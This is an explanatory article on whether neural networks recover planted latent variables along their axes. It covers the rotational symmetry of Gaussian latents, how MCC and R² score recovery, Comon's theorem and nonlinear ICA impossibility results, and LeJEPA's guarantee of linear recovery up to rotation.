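# Symmetric latent variables and whether trained networks recover their axes

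## What does it mean for a network to recover planted variables along their axes?

Representation learning studies how neural networks turn raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into lists of numbers that later computation can use. The list a network computes for an input is called its representation of that input. Researchers often want each number to stand for a separate fact, such as an object's position or its colour. This is hard to check with photographs or text, because nobody has the true list of facts. Experimenters therefore generate synthetic data from hidden quantities they choose, called latent variables, and train a network on the data alone. They then check whether the network's numbers follow the quantities they planted.

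Identifiability theory is the mathematics of when planted variables can be recovered. A latent variable is identifiable if all models that fit the data equally well recover the same variable, up to a specified ambiguity such as a change of sign. The subject grew out of independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, and Gaussian variables have been a difficulty from the start. Independent Gaussian variables of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so that distribution can't distinguish the original variables from rotated blends of them. A network trained on data generated from such variables may still end up with one variable per coordinate. If it does, the cause is the way the data depend on the latents, the architecture, a penalty in the training objective, the optimizer, or luck, rather than the distribution of the latents.

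### The experiment and the ladder of recovery

The experimenter draws a vector of planted variables z = (z₁, …, z_d), usually independent with mean zero and variance one. She turns each draw into an observation x = g(z), where the mixing map g might be a graphics engine or an arbitrary nonlinear function. She then trains an encoder f, a network that maps x to d numbers. Because she kept z, she can study the composite map h(z) = f(g(z)), which gives the representation as a function of the planted variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses this setup. LeJEPA is a training method that pulls the representations of related observations together while keeping their overall distribution close to a Gaussian. In one of the paper's two-dimensional worlds, g simply leaves z₁ unchanged and adds z₁² to z₂, which bends a round cloud of points into a crescent.

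Let d = 2, with z₁ the position p of an object along a track and z₂ its colour c on a scale from red to blue. Suppose the encoder loses no information, so that anyone who knows h can work out both p and c. In the weakest case, h is a nonlinear distortion such as (p, c + p²), where no weighted sum of the two coordinates gives the colour. A stronger case is linear identifiability, where h(z) = Az for some invertible matrix A, for example (2p + c, p + c). Each coordinate is a blend, but subtracting the second from the first gives the position exactly. Stronger still is recovery up to rotation, where h(z) = Qz with Q an orthogonal matrix (reflections count too), for example ((p + c)/√2, (c − p)/√2). This preserves every distance between points, but the coordinates are still blends. The strongest case is a signed permutation such as (−c, p), where each coordinate is one planted variable, possibly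 with its sign flipped and its place in the list changed.

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) define the recovery of individual latents by this last condition. A stricter definition would make little sense, because unlabelled data don't determine whether position increases to the left or to the right, or which variable comes first. The review *Independent component analysis* notes that scale, like sign and order, is undetermined even in the best case, but setting every variance to one fixes the scale.

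Maps like (p³, c) do not fit on the ladder. This one gives each variable its own coordinate, but the first coordinate is a nonlinear function of p. The map (2p + c, p + c), by contrast, is linear but mixes the variables in both coordinates. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate classes of recovery, and much of the paper documents what goes wrong when researchers use a score suited to one class to test a theorem about another.

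### Why a Gaussian cloud has no axes

Independence means that the joint density is the product of the separate densities. For two standard Gaussians the product is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−z₁²/2) · exp(−z₂²/2) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

By Pythagoras, z₁² + z₂² is the squared distance of the point from the centre, so the density depends only on that distance. Its contours are circles, or spheres in higher dimensions, and rotating the distribution by any angle leaves it unchanged. By Maxwell's theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution with independent coordinates that has this property.

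Two independent uniform variables of the same variance, by contrast, fill a square that runs from −√3 to √3 along each axis. The density is zero two units from the centre along an axis, but positive two units out along a diagonal, which is still inside the square. Two independent Laplace variables, with densities proportional to exp(−√2|z|), have diamond-shaped contours with corners on the axes, because their joint density depends only on |z₁| + |z₂|. Three units from the centre, that density is about 5.8 times as high on an axis as on a diagonal. A 45 degree rotation visibly changes either distribution. The only rotations and reflections that leave them unchanged are rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and reflections in the axes or diagonals, which are exactly the signed permutations.

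The symmetry of the Gaussian matters for learning because g is also unknown. For any rotation U, we can define a second world whose latents are Uz and whose mixing map first undoes U and then applies g. Both worlds produce the same observations, and if z is Gaussian, Uz has the same distribution as z. Yet the second world's latents are blends of position and colour. More data will not distinguish the two worlds without a reason to prefer one mixing map to the other. The review *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* gives this argument for linear mixing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that any information about the axes must come from outside the latent distribution, and they look for it in the mixing map. If position affects one set of pixels and colour another, each blend affects both sets.

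### Special neurons and matching neurons

Discussions of neurons and axes often confuse two questions. The first is whether a layer's coordinate directions differ in any way from random directions, in which case the layer has a privileged basis. The second is whether those coordinates match the planted variables.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a word embedding, the list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word, as an example of a representation without a privileged basis. If the embedding is multiplied by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that read it are multiplied by the inverse, the model computes the same function in different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom, because applying it before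 a rotation gives a different result from applying it after. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists other possible causes of a privileged basis, including normalizers, initializers, regularizers and optimizers.

A layer can have a privileged basis that doesn't match the planted variables. For example, if a layer applies a squashing function separately to (p + c)/√2 and (c − p)/√2, those two directions are privileged, but neither follows position alone. Elhage and colleagues note that in trained networks, a privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask what a neuron represents but doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an experiment on what makes directions special. In a small network for handwritten digits, the layer under study had 24 neurons, and its activation function (tanh) acted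 along directions other than the neurons' own axes. After training, the activations lined up with the directions along which tanh acted, not with the individual neurons. This is good evidence that the alignment came from the choice of activation function rather than from a deeper property of neurons. The experiment doesn't test whether privileged directions match planted variables, because handwritten digits come with none.

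A linear output layer might also return exactly (p, c) even though every rotation of that output would serve the later layers equally well, perhaps because the initial weights happened to favor those axes. Establishing a match requires z. If the planted variables are Gaussian, the match can't be detected from the activations alone, because each neuron would have the same bell-shaped distribution as any blend of the variables. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note a related limit of their test of neuron coordinates, which measures how heavy the tails of the activations are. A Gaussian result does not rule out a privileged basis, because the features could be Gaussian.

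### Scoring the match

Two scores dominate the literature. Linear R² measures how well the best linear map, with an intercept, predicts all the planted variables from the whole representation: one minus the squared error of that prediction divided by the total variance of z. Multiplying h by any invertible matrix leaves it unchanged. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, works coordinate by coordinate. One computes the absolute correlation between every planted variable and every learned coordinate, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages over the pairs:

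MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) · Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, h_π(i))|.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces MCC to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. It also describes how researchers use MCC when the true variables are unknown, by computing it between two training runs started from different random weights. The same passage ranks MCC below R and wrongly ranks R below R², since squaring a number between zero and one makes it smaller. A representation with the right axes and a lot of noise can have an MCC of 0.7 and an R² of only 0.49.

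For independent standard Gaussian p and c, the examples above score as follows.

| Form of recovery | h(p, c) | Linear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear distortion | (p, c + p²) | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| One variable per coordinate, one bent | (p³, c) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Invertible linear map | (2p + c, p + c) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | ((p + c)/√2, (c − p)/√2) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Signed permutation | (−c, p) | 1 | 1 |

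R² separates the linear cases from the others but does not distinguish between the last three rows. MCC does distinguish the signed permutation, but it does not rise steadily down the table. The rotation has the lowest MCC of any row, even though it preserves the whole geometry of z.

Under a rotation Q, the correlation between zᵢ and the j-th coordinate of h is the entry of Q in row j and column i, because the planted variables are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In two dimensions those entries are the cosine and sine of the angle θ, up to sign, and MCC is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. MCC is therefore at least about 0.71. It averages 2√2/π, or about 0.90, over all angles, and exceeds 0.95 for two in five random rotations. An MCC of 0.95 from a single two-dimensional run is thus very little evidence that the network has recovered the axes.

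The chance level is much lower in high dimensions. The squares of the entries in each row of Q sum to one, so a typical entry has size about 1/√d. At d = 100 that is 0.1, and the largest entry in a row of a random rotation is only about 0.27. An MCC of 0.5 would therefore be well above chance at d = 100, though no rotation in two dimensions can score that low. Zheng and colleagues approximate the score of an arbitrary rotation as √(2 ln d / d), which gives 0.30 at d = 100, a little too high.

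Klindt and colleagues report R² above 0.999 for worlds with up to 2,048 latent variables, under a theorem that allows any rotation of those variables. A random rotation in 2,048 dimensions would have an MCC of roughly 0.09. Zheng and colleagues trained image encoders with LeJEPA on two worlds of eight Gaussian factors each. The encoders reached an R² of about 0.92 in both, with MCCs of 0.63 and 0.59. These MCCs give no sign that training preferred the planted axes, because the largest entry in a row of a random eight-dimensional rotation averages 0.65, and the one-to-one pairing can only lower the mean.

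Small samples add a second source of chance matches. If the representation is pure noise, its correlations with z scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n samples, and the pairing selects the largest ones. Joshi and colleagues show that the score for m learned coordinates then grows like √(2 ln m / n). With only two samples per coordinate, they measured an MCC of 0.83 for a representation that contained no information, and they consider the score unreliable below about ten samples per coordinate. Correlation among the planted variables also inflates the MCC, to as much as 0.97 for a representation that mixes them.

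Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, choose the best-matching feature for each concept on one dataset and measure the correlation on another, in which the concepts vary independently. This guards against matches that look strong because of sampling noise, but not against rotation, because a blend that correlates with position at 0.71 does so on every dataset. To test for rotation, one can score the same representation against many randomly rotated copies of z. In a Gaussian world, each copy is statistically as valid a set of latent variables as the original, so the score against z indicates a preference for the planted axes only if it stands out from the scores against the copies.

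### Where the axes matter

The distinction matters when someone reads or changes one coordinate at a time. An interpretability researcher who labels a neuron "position" is wrong if the neuron responds to a mix of position and colour. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. They also tested how well single coordinates predict the factors in one of their image worlds. For each factor, they used a handful of labelled examples to select one coordinate, then predicted the factor with a straight-line fit from that coordinate alone. On the LeJEPA representation, the R² of this readout was −0.08, worse than guessing the average every time. Rotating the same representation towards the planted axes with their method raised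 it to 0.88, while the R² from all coordinates together stayed at 0.92.

Some uses of the recovered variables do not depend on the axes. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotation does not change a planner's costs, as when the cost depends only on the distance to a goal, the planner finds the same plan at the same cost in Qz as in z, for any Q.

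## When does the distribution of the data single out the axes?

In the simplest case, the mixing map is a square, invertible matrix A, so x = Az, and the d latent variables are independent with variance one. This is the setting of linear independent component analysis (ICA), whose literature calls the latent variables sources. The covariances of the data partly determine A, because the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. That matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, while A has d² unknowns. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of free angles in a d-dimensional rotation. With eight variables, there are 36 equations for 64 unknowns, which leaves 28 angles undetermined.

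Analysts therefore usually begin by whitening the data, transforming x linearly so that its covariance matrix becomes the identity. The whitened data then differ from z only by an orthogonal matrix, and covariances contain no information about that matrix. If every latent variable is Gaussian, the rest of the distribution contains no information about it either, because a Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its mean and covariance. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where it is called factor rotation.

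### Comon's theorem

In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that the rest of the distribution fixes the rotation if at most one latent variable is Gaussian. Forré (2026) states the theorem as follows in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. Let x = Az, where A is invertible and the components of z are independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. Suppose that x = By as well, where B is invertible and the components of y are independent and non-constant. Then y contains the same variables as z, up to order, scale and a constant shift. If the components of y and z all have mean zero and variance one, y is a signed permutation of z.

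The key step is a result that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the theorem's "somewhat curious" condition on Gaussians to this result.

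To get from there to Comon's theorem, we whiten the data, so that y = Qz with Q orthogonal. Each component of y is a weighted sum of the latent variables, and any two components are independent. A non-Gaussian variable can therefore appear in only one component of y, so its column of Q has a single nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. If at most one variable is Gaussian, at most one column can differ from this pattern. That column is orthogonal to all the others, so its only nonzero entry is in the one row where the others are all zero, and Q is a signed permutation.

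For two variables with smooth densities, a few lines of calculus show why independence is so restrictive. (This is a small case of the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give for any number of variables.) Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the two densities, and let y be z rotated by an angle t. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, the log density of y is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. In terms of z, that derivative is

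sin t · cos t · (ℓ₂″(z₂) − ℓ₁″(z₁)).

Unless t is a multiple of 90 degrees, ℓ₁″(z₁) must equal ℓ₂″(z₂) for every pair of values. Since z₁ and z₂ can vary separately, both sides equal the same constant. Both log densities are then quadratic, so both variables are Gaussian. The equation fails if only one is Gaussian, which is why the theorem can allow one Gaussian variable. The Laplace density has a corner and the uniform density has jumps, so this calculus argument does not cover them. Forré's proof covers them because it uses characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of distributions), which exist for every random variable.

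### What blending does to kurtosis

Excess kurtosis makes the theorem visible in a single number. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent with mean zero, variance one and the same excess kurtosis k, so that the average of z⁴ is 3 + k for each. The blend w = z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t also has variance one. When we expand w⁴ and take the average, the terms with odd powers vanish, which leaves

E[w⁴] = (3 + k)(cos⁴t + sin⁴t) + 6 cos²t sin²t.

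The terms without k add up to 3(cos²t + sin²t)², which is 3. The excess kurtosis of the blend is therefore k(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

| Angle t | cos⁴t + sin⁴t | Two Laplace variables | Two uniform variables | Two Gaussian variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.875 | 2.63 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.625 | 1.88 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

Excess kurtosis is positive for heavy-tailed variables and negative for light-tailed ones, but in both cases it is furthest from zero on the planted axes. The direction with the largest absolute excess kurtosis is therefore an axis. Forré proves the same for any number of independent variables. The excess kurtosis of a unit-variance blend with weights wᵢ is the sum of wᵢ⁴kᵢ, where kᵢ is the excess kurtosis of variable i. Its absolute value peaks exactly on the axis of the variable with the largest |kᵢ|, or on several axes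 if there is a tie. For Gaussian variables, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, so it can't identify the axes.

Because of the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts. An equally weighted sum of 100 independent Laplace variables has an excess kurtosis of only 0.03, but it is still not Gaussian. A weighted sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every variable with a nonzero weight is Gaussian. This is a lemma of Cramér's, which *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) uses to prove Comon's theorem.

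Kurtosis can fail to identify axes that the full distribution determines. Consider a variable that is zero two thirds of the time and otherwise √3 or −√3 with equal probability. Its excess kurtosis is zero, and so is that of any weighted sum of two independent copies. Yet a scatter plot of the two copies is a square grid of nine points, whose axes are easy to see. Comon's theorem covers this case because its condition is non-Gaussianity rather than nonzero kurtosis.

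The theorem also assumes that we know the distribution of x exactly. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, stress that identifiability of any kind assumes infinite data. The difference between infinite and finite data matters when the variables are nearly Gaussian. If k = 0.1, the excess kurtosis ranges from 0.1 on the axes to 0.05 halfway between them, and this gap is about the same size as the sampling error of a single estimate from 10,000 observations.

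### Worlds with some symmetric variables

Many worlds are only partly symmetric. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are Laplace and z₃ and z₄ are Gaussian. The Darmois–Skitovich argument still applies to the Laplace variables, so each gets its own coordinate. The Gaussian variables can mix with each other but not with the Laplace variables. Q is then a signed permutation of the first two variables together with an arbitrary rotation or reflection of the last two. Forré proves more generally that any column of B that is not proportional to a column of A must belong to a Gaussian variable.

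A method that extracts everything the distribution of these four variables determines will have a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of about 0.95 on average, because the Laplace pair scores 1 and a randomly rotated Gaussian pair averages 0.90. Separate scores for each variable would show that two axes are right and two are arbitrary, whereas a reader could easily mistake an MCC of 0.95 for near-perfect recovery with a little noise.

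Symmetry can also remain within a group of non-Gaussian variables if they depend on each other. For example, an object's horizontal and vertical position might be uniformly distributed over a disc, and two colour coordinates over a second disc, independently of the first. The two position coordinates are dependent, since an object at the far right must be near the middle vertically. Any direction within the position plane or within the colour plane has an excess kurtosis of −1, while an equal blend of position and colour has −0.5. The data are therefore enough to separate position from colour, but not to identify which direction in the position plane is horizontal.

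Independent subspace analysis adapts ICA to such worlds by assuming that the latent variables fall into groups that are independent of one another, while variables within a group may depend on each other in any way. If no group splits further into independent parts and no Gaussian part can be separated off, the distribution determines the subspace that each group spans. Independence between the groups does not determine the coordinates within a subspace. If an experimenter has built a position and a colour into the data, the data may therefore determine only their subspaces, and a score for single coordinates would count recovering those subspaces as a failure.

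### More variables than observations

The argument so far needs at least as many observed numbers as latent variables. If there are more latent variables than that, A is a wide matrix, and two questions that previously had the same answer can now have different answers: whether the data determine the columns of A, which are the directions along which the latent variables act, and whether the data determine the values of z behind a given observation.

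Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, collect what is known about when the data determine the columns of A. If none of the latent variables is Gaussian, the data determine the columns up to order and scale exactly when no two of them lie on the same line, however many there are. The covariance matrix of x is not enough to determine them, because it is a sum with one term for each column, and infinitely many other sets of columns give the same sum. The fourth-order cumulants of x, which extend excess kurtosis to combinations of four coordinates, form a larger array that is also a sum of one term per column, but such an array can often be split into these terms in only one way. Gaussian variables add nothing to the array, because all their cumulants beyond the second are zero.

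When there are more latent variables than observed numbers, a single Gaussian variable can make the columns of A unidentifiable, which it cannot do in the square case. Wang and Seigal construct an example with two observed numbers and three latent variables, in which the third column of A could equally well be (1, 1) or (1, 2). The two explanations assign Gaussian noise to different latent variables, which are otherwise non-Gaussian. Wang and Seigal show that for a typical A with I observed numbers, the columns remain identifiable with one Gaussian variable as long as there are no more than I(I − 1)/2 latent variables, which is 45 for ten observed numbers.

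Knowing the columns of A does not give us z, because two equations do not determine three unknowns. Wang and Seigal note that the latent values cannot be recovered once the latent variables outnumber the observed variables. Sparsity can make recovery possible. If only one of the three latent variables is nonzero at a time, every observation lies on one of three lines through the origin, each in the direction of a column of A. An observation's line identifies the active variable, and its distance from the origin gives that variable's value, up to scale and sign.

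Dictionary learning studies the general case, in which at most k of many latent variables are nonzero at once. The observations then lie on k-dimensional planes, one for each combination of active variables, and each column of A is a direction that several planes share. Suppose any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. If two k-sparse vectors z and z′ produce the same observation, then A(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, it must be zero, so each observation has only one k-sparse explanation. With enough observations of enough combinations, any matrix of the same size that explains the data with k active variables at a time has the same columns as A, up to order and scale.

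This argument relies on the zeros, not independence. A rotated sparse vector generally has no zeros, so a rotated explanation fails the sparsity requirement. The active values may even be Gaussian. A variable that is zero nine times in ten and Gaussian otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 27. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that ICA and a probabilistic form of dictionary learning are almost the same model, and that the only real differences are that dictionary learning has more latent variables and includes noise.

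### Why non-Gaussianity stops helping

Neural networks can undo nonlinear mixing maps, but Comon's theorem does not extend to these maps. Even if the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that is not enough to identify the axes for an arbitrary invertible g. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the nonlinear problem has a vast number of wrong solutions, using a construction that Darmois had found in 1952.

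Any quantity that depends on both position p and colour c can be turned into one of two independent variables with the same distributions as p and c. For example, let u = p + c², and for each object let v be the fraction of objects with the same u that have a lower colour value. Among objects with a given u, v is uniformly distributed between zero and one. Since this holds for every u, v is independent of u. No information is lost, because u and v together determine c, and then p = u − c². Stretching u and v separately keeps them independent and can give them exactly the distributions that p and c had. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) puts it, if independence is the only criterion, "we could consider any of the observed variables an independent component".

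Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into an impossibility theorem for representation learning, and trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. Their theorem concerns any two or more independent latent variables with densities. For every such z there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. The proof builds f in three steps:

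1. Replace each variable by its percentile, using its distribution function, and replace the percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian has there. The variables are now independent standard Gaussians.
2. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. The distribution stays the same, but each coordinate now mixes all the variables.
3. Undo the first step, turning each Gaussian value back into a percentile and then into a value of the original distribution.

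In the uniform square from the last section, for example, the point z = (0.87, 0.87) is at the 75th percentile of both variables. The corresponding Gaussian values are (0.67, 0.67). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.95, 0), at the 83rd and 50th percentiles, which correspond to (1.14, 0) in the square. An ordinary rotation of z would have given (1.22, 0), which is not very different. The difference is larger near the corners. An ordinary rotation moves (1.70, 1.70) to (2.40, 0), well outside the square, so an observer could see that something was wrong. The three-step map moves it to (1.73, 0), just inside the edge. This map takes the square onto itself and keeps the density uniform.

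A world whose latent variables are f(z) and whose mixing map is g after f⁻¹ produces the same observations as the original world, and in both the latent variables are independent and uniform. No method that uses only x can therefore recover the correct latent variables in both worlds. Locatello and colleagues conclude that successful unsupervised recovery requires assumptions about the model and about the data, and that these assumptions have to match. They don't rule out recovery in practice, since real mixing maps may have structure that a learner can exploit.

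Non-Gaussian variables still have an advantage that the theorem does not account for. For uniform variables, the false world needs a more complicated mixing map. If g is linear, g after f⁻¹ is curved, and a learner that prefers simple maps would have reason to reject it. For Gaussian variables, the first and third steps do nothing, and f is an ordinary rotation. The false world's map is then linear whenever the true one is, and a network with a dense first layer can absorb the rotation into its weights without extra units. A general preference for smooth or simple maps can therefore help recover the axes of uniform variables, but not those of Gaussian variables unless its measure of simplicity depends on the axes.

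### What "the true axes" can mean

Xi and Bloem-Reddy give one rule that covers all these cases. A transformation of the latent variables is undetectable exactly when it turns one permitted latent distribution into another and the mixing map that compensates for it is also permitted. Permitting fewer distributions or fewer mixing maps can rule out some undetectable transformations but cannot add any. The results below assume independent latent variables with mean zero and variance one, and as many observed numbers as latent variables.

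| Latent variables | Mixing map | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|
| All Gaussian | Linear | Any rotation or reflection |
| At most one Gaussian | Linear | Signed permutations |
| All Gaussian | Unrestricted | Any rotation or reflection, and many nonlinear blends |
| At most one Gaussian | Unrestricted | Many nonlinear blends |

The rotated second world from the last section, with latents Rz and mixing map g ∘ R⁻¹, exists for any latent distribution. If z is uniform, we can object to describing the data this way because the components of Rz are dependent, but we can't make that objection if z is Gaussian. In the Gaussian case, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 generated the data just as much as z₁ did, so calling z₁ a true variable has to mean something other than that it generated the data.

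*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a ball on a field. We can describe the ball's position by two Cartesian coordinates or by a distance and an angle, and each pair is a nonlinear function of the other. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, only the Cartesian coordinates are independent of each other. If the field is round and the origin is at its centre, only the distance and angle are. If the position follows a symmetric Gaussian around the origin, the coordinates in both pairs are independent of each other, and the Cartesian coordinates remain so however we rotate their axes.

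The axes can still be special in relation to something else. They may be special for the mixing map, as when a graphics engine uses position to place an object and colour to paint it. But some mixing maps have no special axes. If the first step multiplies z by a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, for instance, rotating z is equivalent to drawing another matrix from the same distribution. The axes may also be special for a task, such as sorting objects by colour alone. Xi and Bloem-Reddy define a task as identifiable if its result is the same for all the worlds that fit the data. Sorting by the first latent variable of a Gaussian world fails this test unless something else fixes the axis. Finally, side information that comes with the observations may single out the axes.

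The literature offers four main ways to restore identifiability in the nonlinear case:

- **Auxiliary variables.** If an observed label, such as the country a measurement comes from, changes the distributions of the latent variables in enough different ways, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that one can recover each variable up to a distortion of its own.
- **Time structure.** In a time series, independent latent variables must be independent across all time lags as well as at each moment, and these extra constraints can rule out the false solutions.
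- **Interventions.** If someone changes one latent variable and leaves the rest alone, a comparison of the data before and after can reveal its direction.
- **Restricted mixing maps.** If g belongs to a sufficiently narrow class, such as the conformal maps (those that preserve angles) in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, the map that would compensate for a false set of variables falls outside the class.

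Some of these remedies help less than others with Gaussian variables. Simon and colleagues require each latent variable to move the observation in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, and prove that independent latent variables are then identifiable, again with at most one Gaussian among them. Their proof sketch for conformal maps shows why the exception is needed. Because the latent variables are independent, the map between two competing sets of them must preserve volume, up to a rescaling of each coordinate. Because of conformality, it must also preserve angles. A map that preserves both is a rigid motion, so the restriction rules out all nonlinear blends but leaves a linear ICA problem, in which Gaussian variables can still be rotated.

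Interventions can identify the axes of Gaussian variables that are otherwise known only up to a rotation. For example, shifting position alone moves every point in the same direction, and that direction is the position axis. Time structure also helps if the variables behave differently over time, for example if position changes slowly and colour quickly. If they all change at the same rate, as in the paired observations that Klindt and colleagues analyse, the data determine Gaussian variables only up to a rotation.

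## How much of a Gaussian world can be recovered?

Single observations are not enough to distinguish Gaussian latent variables from their rotations or nonlinear blends. Klindt and colleagues prove that pairs of related observations rule out the blends, leaving only the rotation unknown. Zheng and colleagues then recover the rotation from the pattern of which latent variables affect which observed ones.

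### Pairs of views

The two observations in a pair might be neighbouring frames of a video. The first shows the world in state z and the second in state

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a latent variable and its own later value. The shrinkage and the noise balance, so z′ has the same distribution as z. Every variable changes at the same rate.

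LeJEPA makes the representations of the two views similar by minimizing the alignment loss E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². A constant representation would make this loss zero. The Gaussian penalty, called SIGReg, prevents this solution by comparing random one-dimensional projections of the representations with a Gaussian. The theorem treats the penalty as a strict constraint that h(z) must have exactly a standard Gaussian distribution, with as many coordinates as there are latent variables.

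The constraint alone would not be enough. In one of Klindt and colleagues' two-dimensional worlds, g rotates each point around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. Every circle around the centre maps onto itself, so the observations are already Gaussian, and an encoder that copied them would satisfy the constraint. But two nearby states at different distances from the centre rotate by different angles and end up further apart, which raises the alignment loss.

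### How alignment removes nonlinearity

Under the constraint, every coordinate of h has mean zero and variance one, so the loss becomes

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² = 2d − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)].

Minimizing it means maximizing each coordinate's correlation across the two views. To find the maximum, the proof splits each hᵢ into Hermite components, polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The degree-one components are the latent variables themselves. The degree-two components are products such as z₁z₂ and centred squares such as (z₁² − 1)/√2.

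The centred square shows what happens between views. Averaging over the noise gives

E[z₁′² − 1 | z₁] = ρ²z₁² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z₁² − 1).

The square therefore has a correlation of ρ² across views, whereas z₁ has a correlation of ρ. The product z₁z₂ also gets ρ², because each factor shrinks by ρ. A component of degree k gets ρᵏ, and different components do not correlate across views. If a share wₖ of the variance of hᵢ lies in degree k, then

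E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)] = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only when w₁ = 1. At ρ = 0.95, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.95, and one with a tenth of its variance in degree two has 0.945. The difference is small, but no nonlinear component can make up for it elsewhere. At the optimum h(z) = Az for some matrix A, and since the covariance of h must be the identity, A is an orthogonal matrix Q. The loss is 2(1 − ρ)d for every Q, so the objective has no preferred axes.

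A second theorem covers encoders that only come close to the optimum. Let δ be the excess alignment loss, ε the deviation of the covariance from the identity, and D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Then some Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

At ρ = 0.95, an excess loss of 0.0095 allows D = 0.1. The bound is loose when ρ is near zero or one, because almost unrelated or almost identical pairs do little to distinguish linear from nonlinear features.

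*SplitJEPA* (2026) points out that the free rotation can also mix latent variables that should stay the same between two views with variables that should change, so the learner's coordinates don't show which part of the state is constant.

The proof depends on the latent variables changing at equal rates. Suppose position has ρ = 0.95 and colour has ρ = 0.85. The centred square of position then has ρ = 0.90, higher than colour. If the constraint covers only the covariance, the encoder lowers its loss by dropping colour and representing position twice, once directly and once squared. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in trained encoders.

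With milder differences, say 0.95 and 0.92, the optimum is again a rotation of z. A simple eigenvalue calculation could now find the axes from the data, because the covariance between the two views' representations is Q diag(0.95, 0.92) Qᵀ, and its eigenvectors are the planted directions. But LeJEPA's alignment loss depends only on the trace of this matrix, which is 1.87 for every Q, so it does not use this information.

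### Why only Gaussian latents get the linear guarantee

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds with independent latent variables, the same distribution in both views, and noise that is added independently of the current state. If every optimal encoder in such a world is linear, the latents must be Gaussian.

The converse is almost immediate if the representation must be Gaussian, because Qz can be Gaussian only if z is. The version that assumes only identity covariance is more informative. Under that assumption, the optimal encoder computes the functions of z that change most slowly. For a single variable under continuous random motion, the slowest function is always increasing or always decreasing, but it is linear only if the derivative of the log density is linear in z. The log density is then quadratic, so z is Gaussian.

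Suppose a uniform variable z moves at random between walls at −√3 and √3. The non-constant function of z that changes most slowly is sin(πz/(2√3)), which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards the walls. Several such variables with the same motion would give a representation that is a rotation of their sines. A linear readout of the original variables would still reach an R² of 0.986, so linear recovery can be very accurate in practice even when the guarantee fails.

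This example also reconciles the theorem with linear ICA, which fails when the variables are Gaussian. In the uniform world, the sines are independent and not Gaussian, so linear ICA applied to the representation could find their axes, though the recovered variables would still be slightly bent. In the Gaussian world, the variables aren't bent, but their axes stay unknown. Klindt and colleagues say that their theory "inverts the classical ICA narrative", but the two results concern different ambiguities. Linear ICA starts from a linear mixture and only has to find a rotation, while alignment removes distortion and leaves the rotation unknown.

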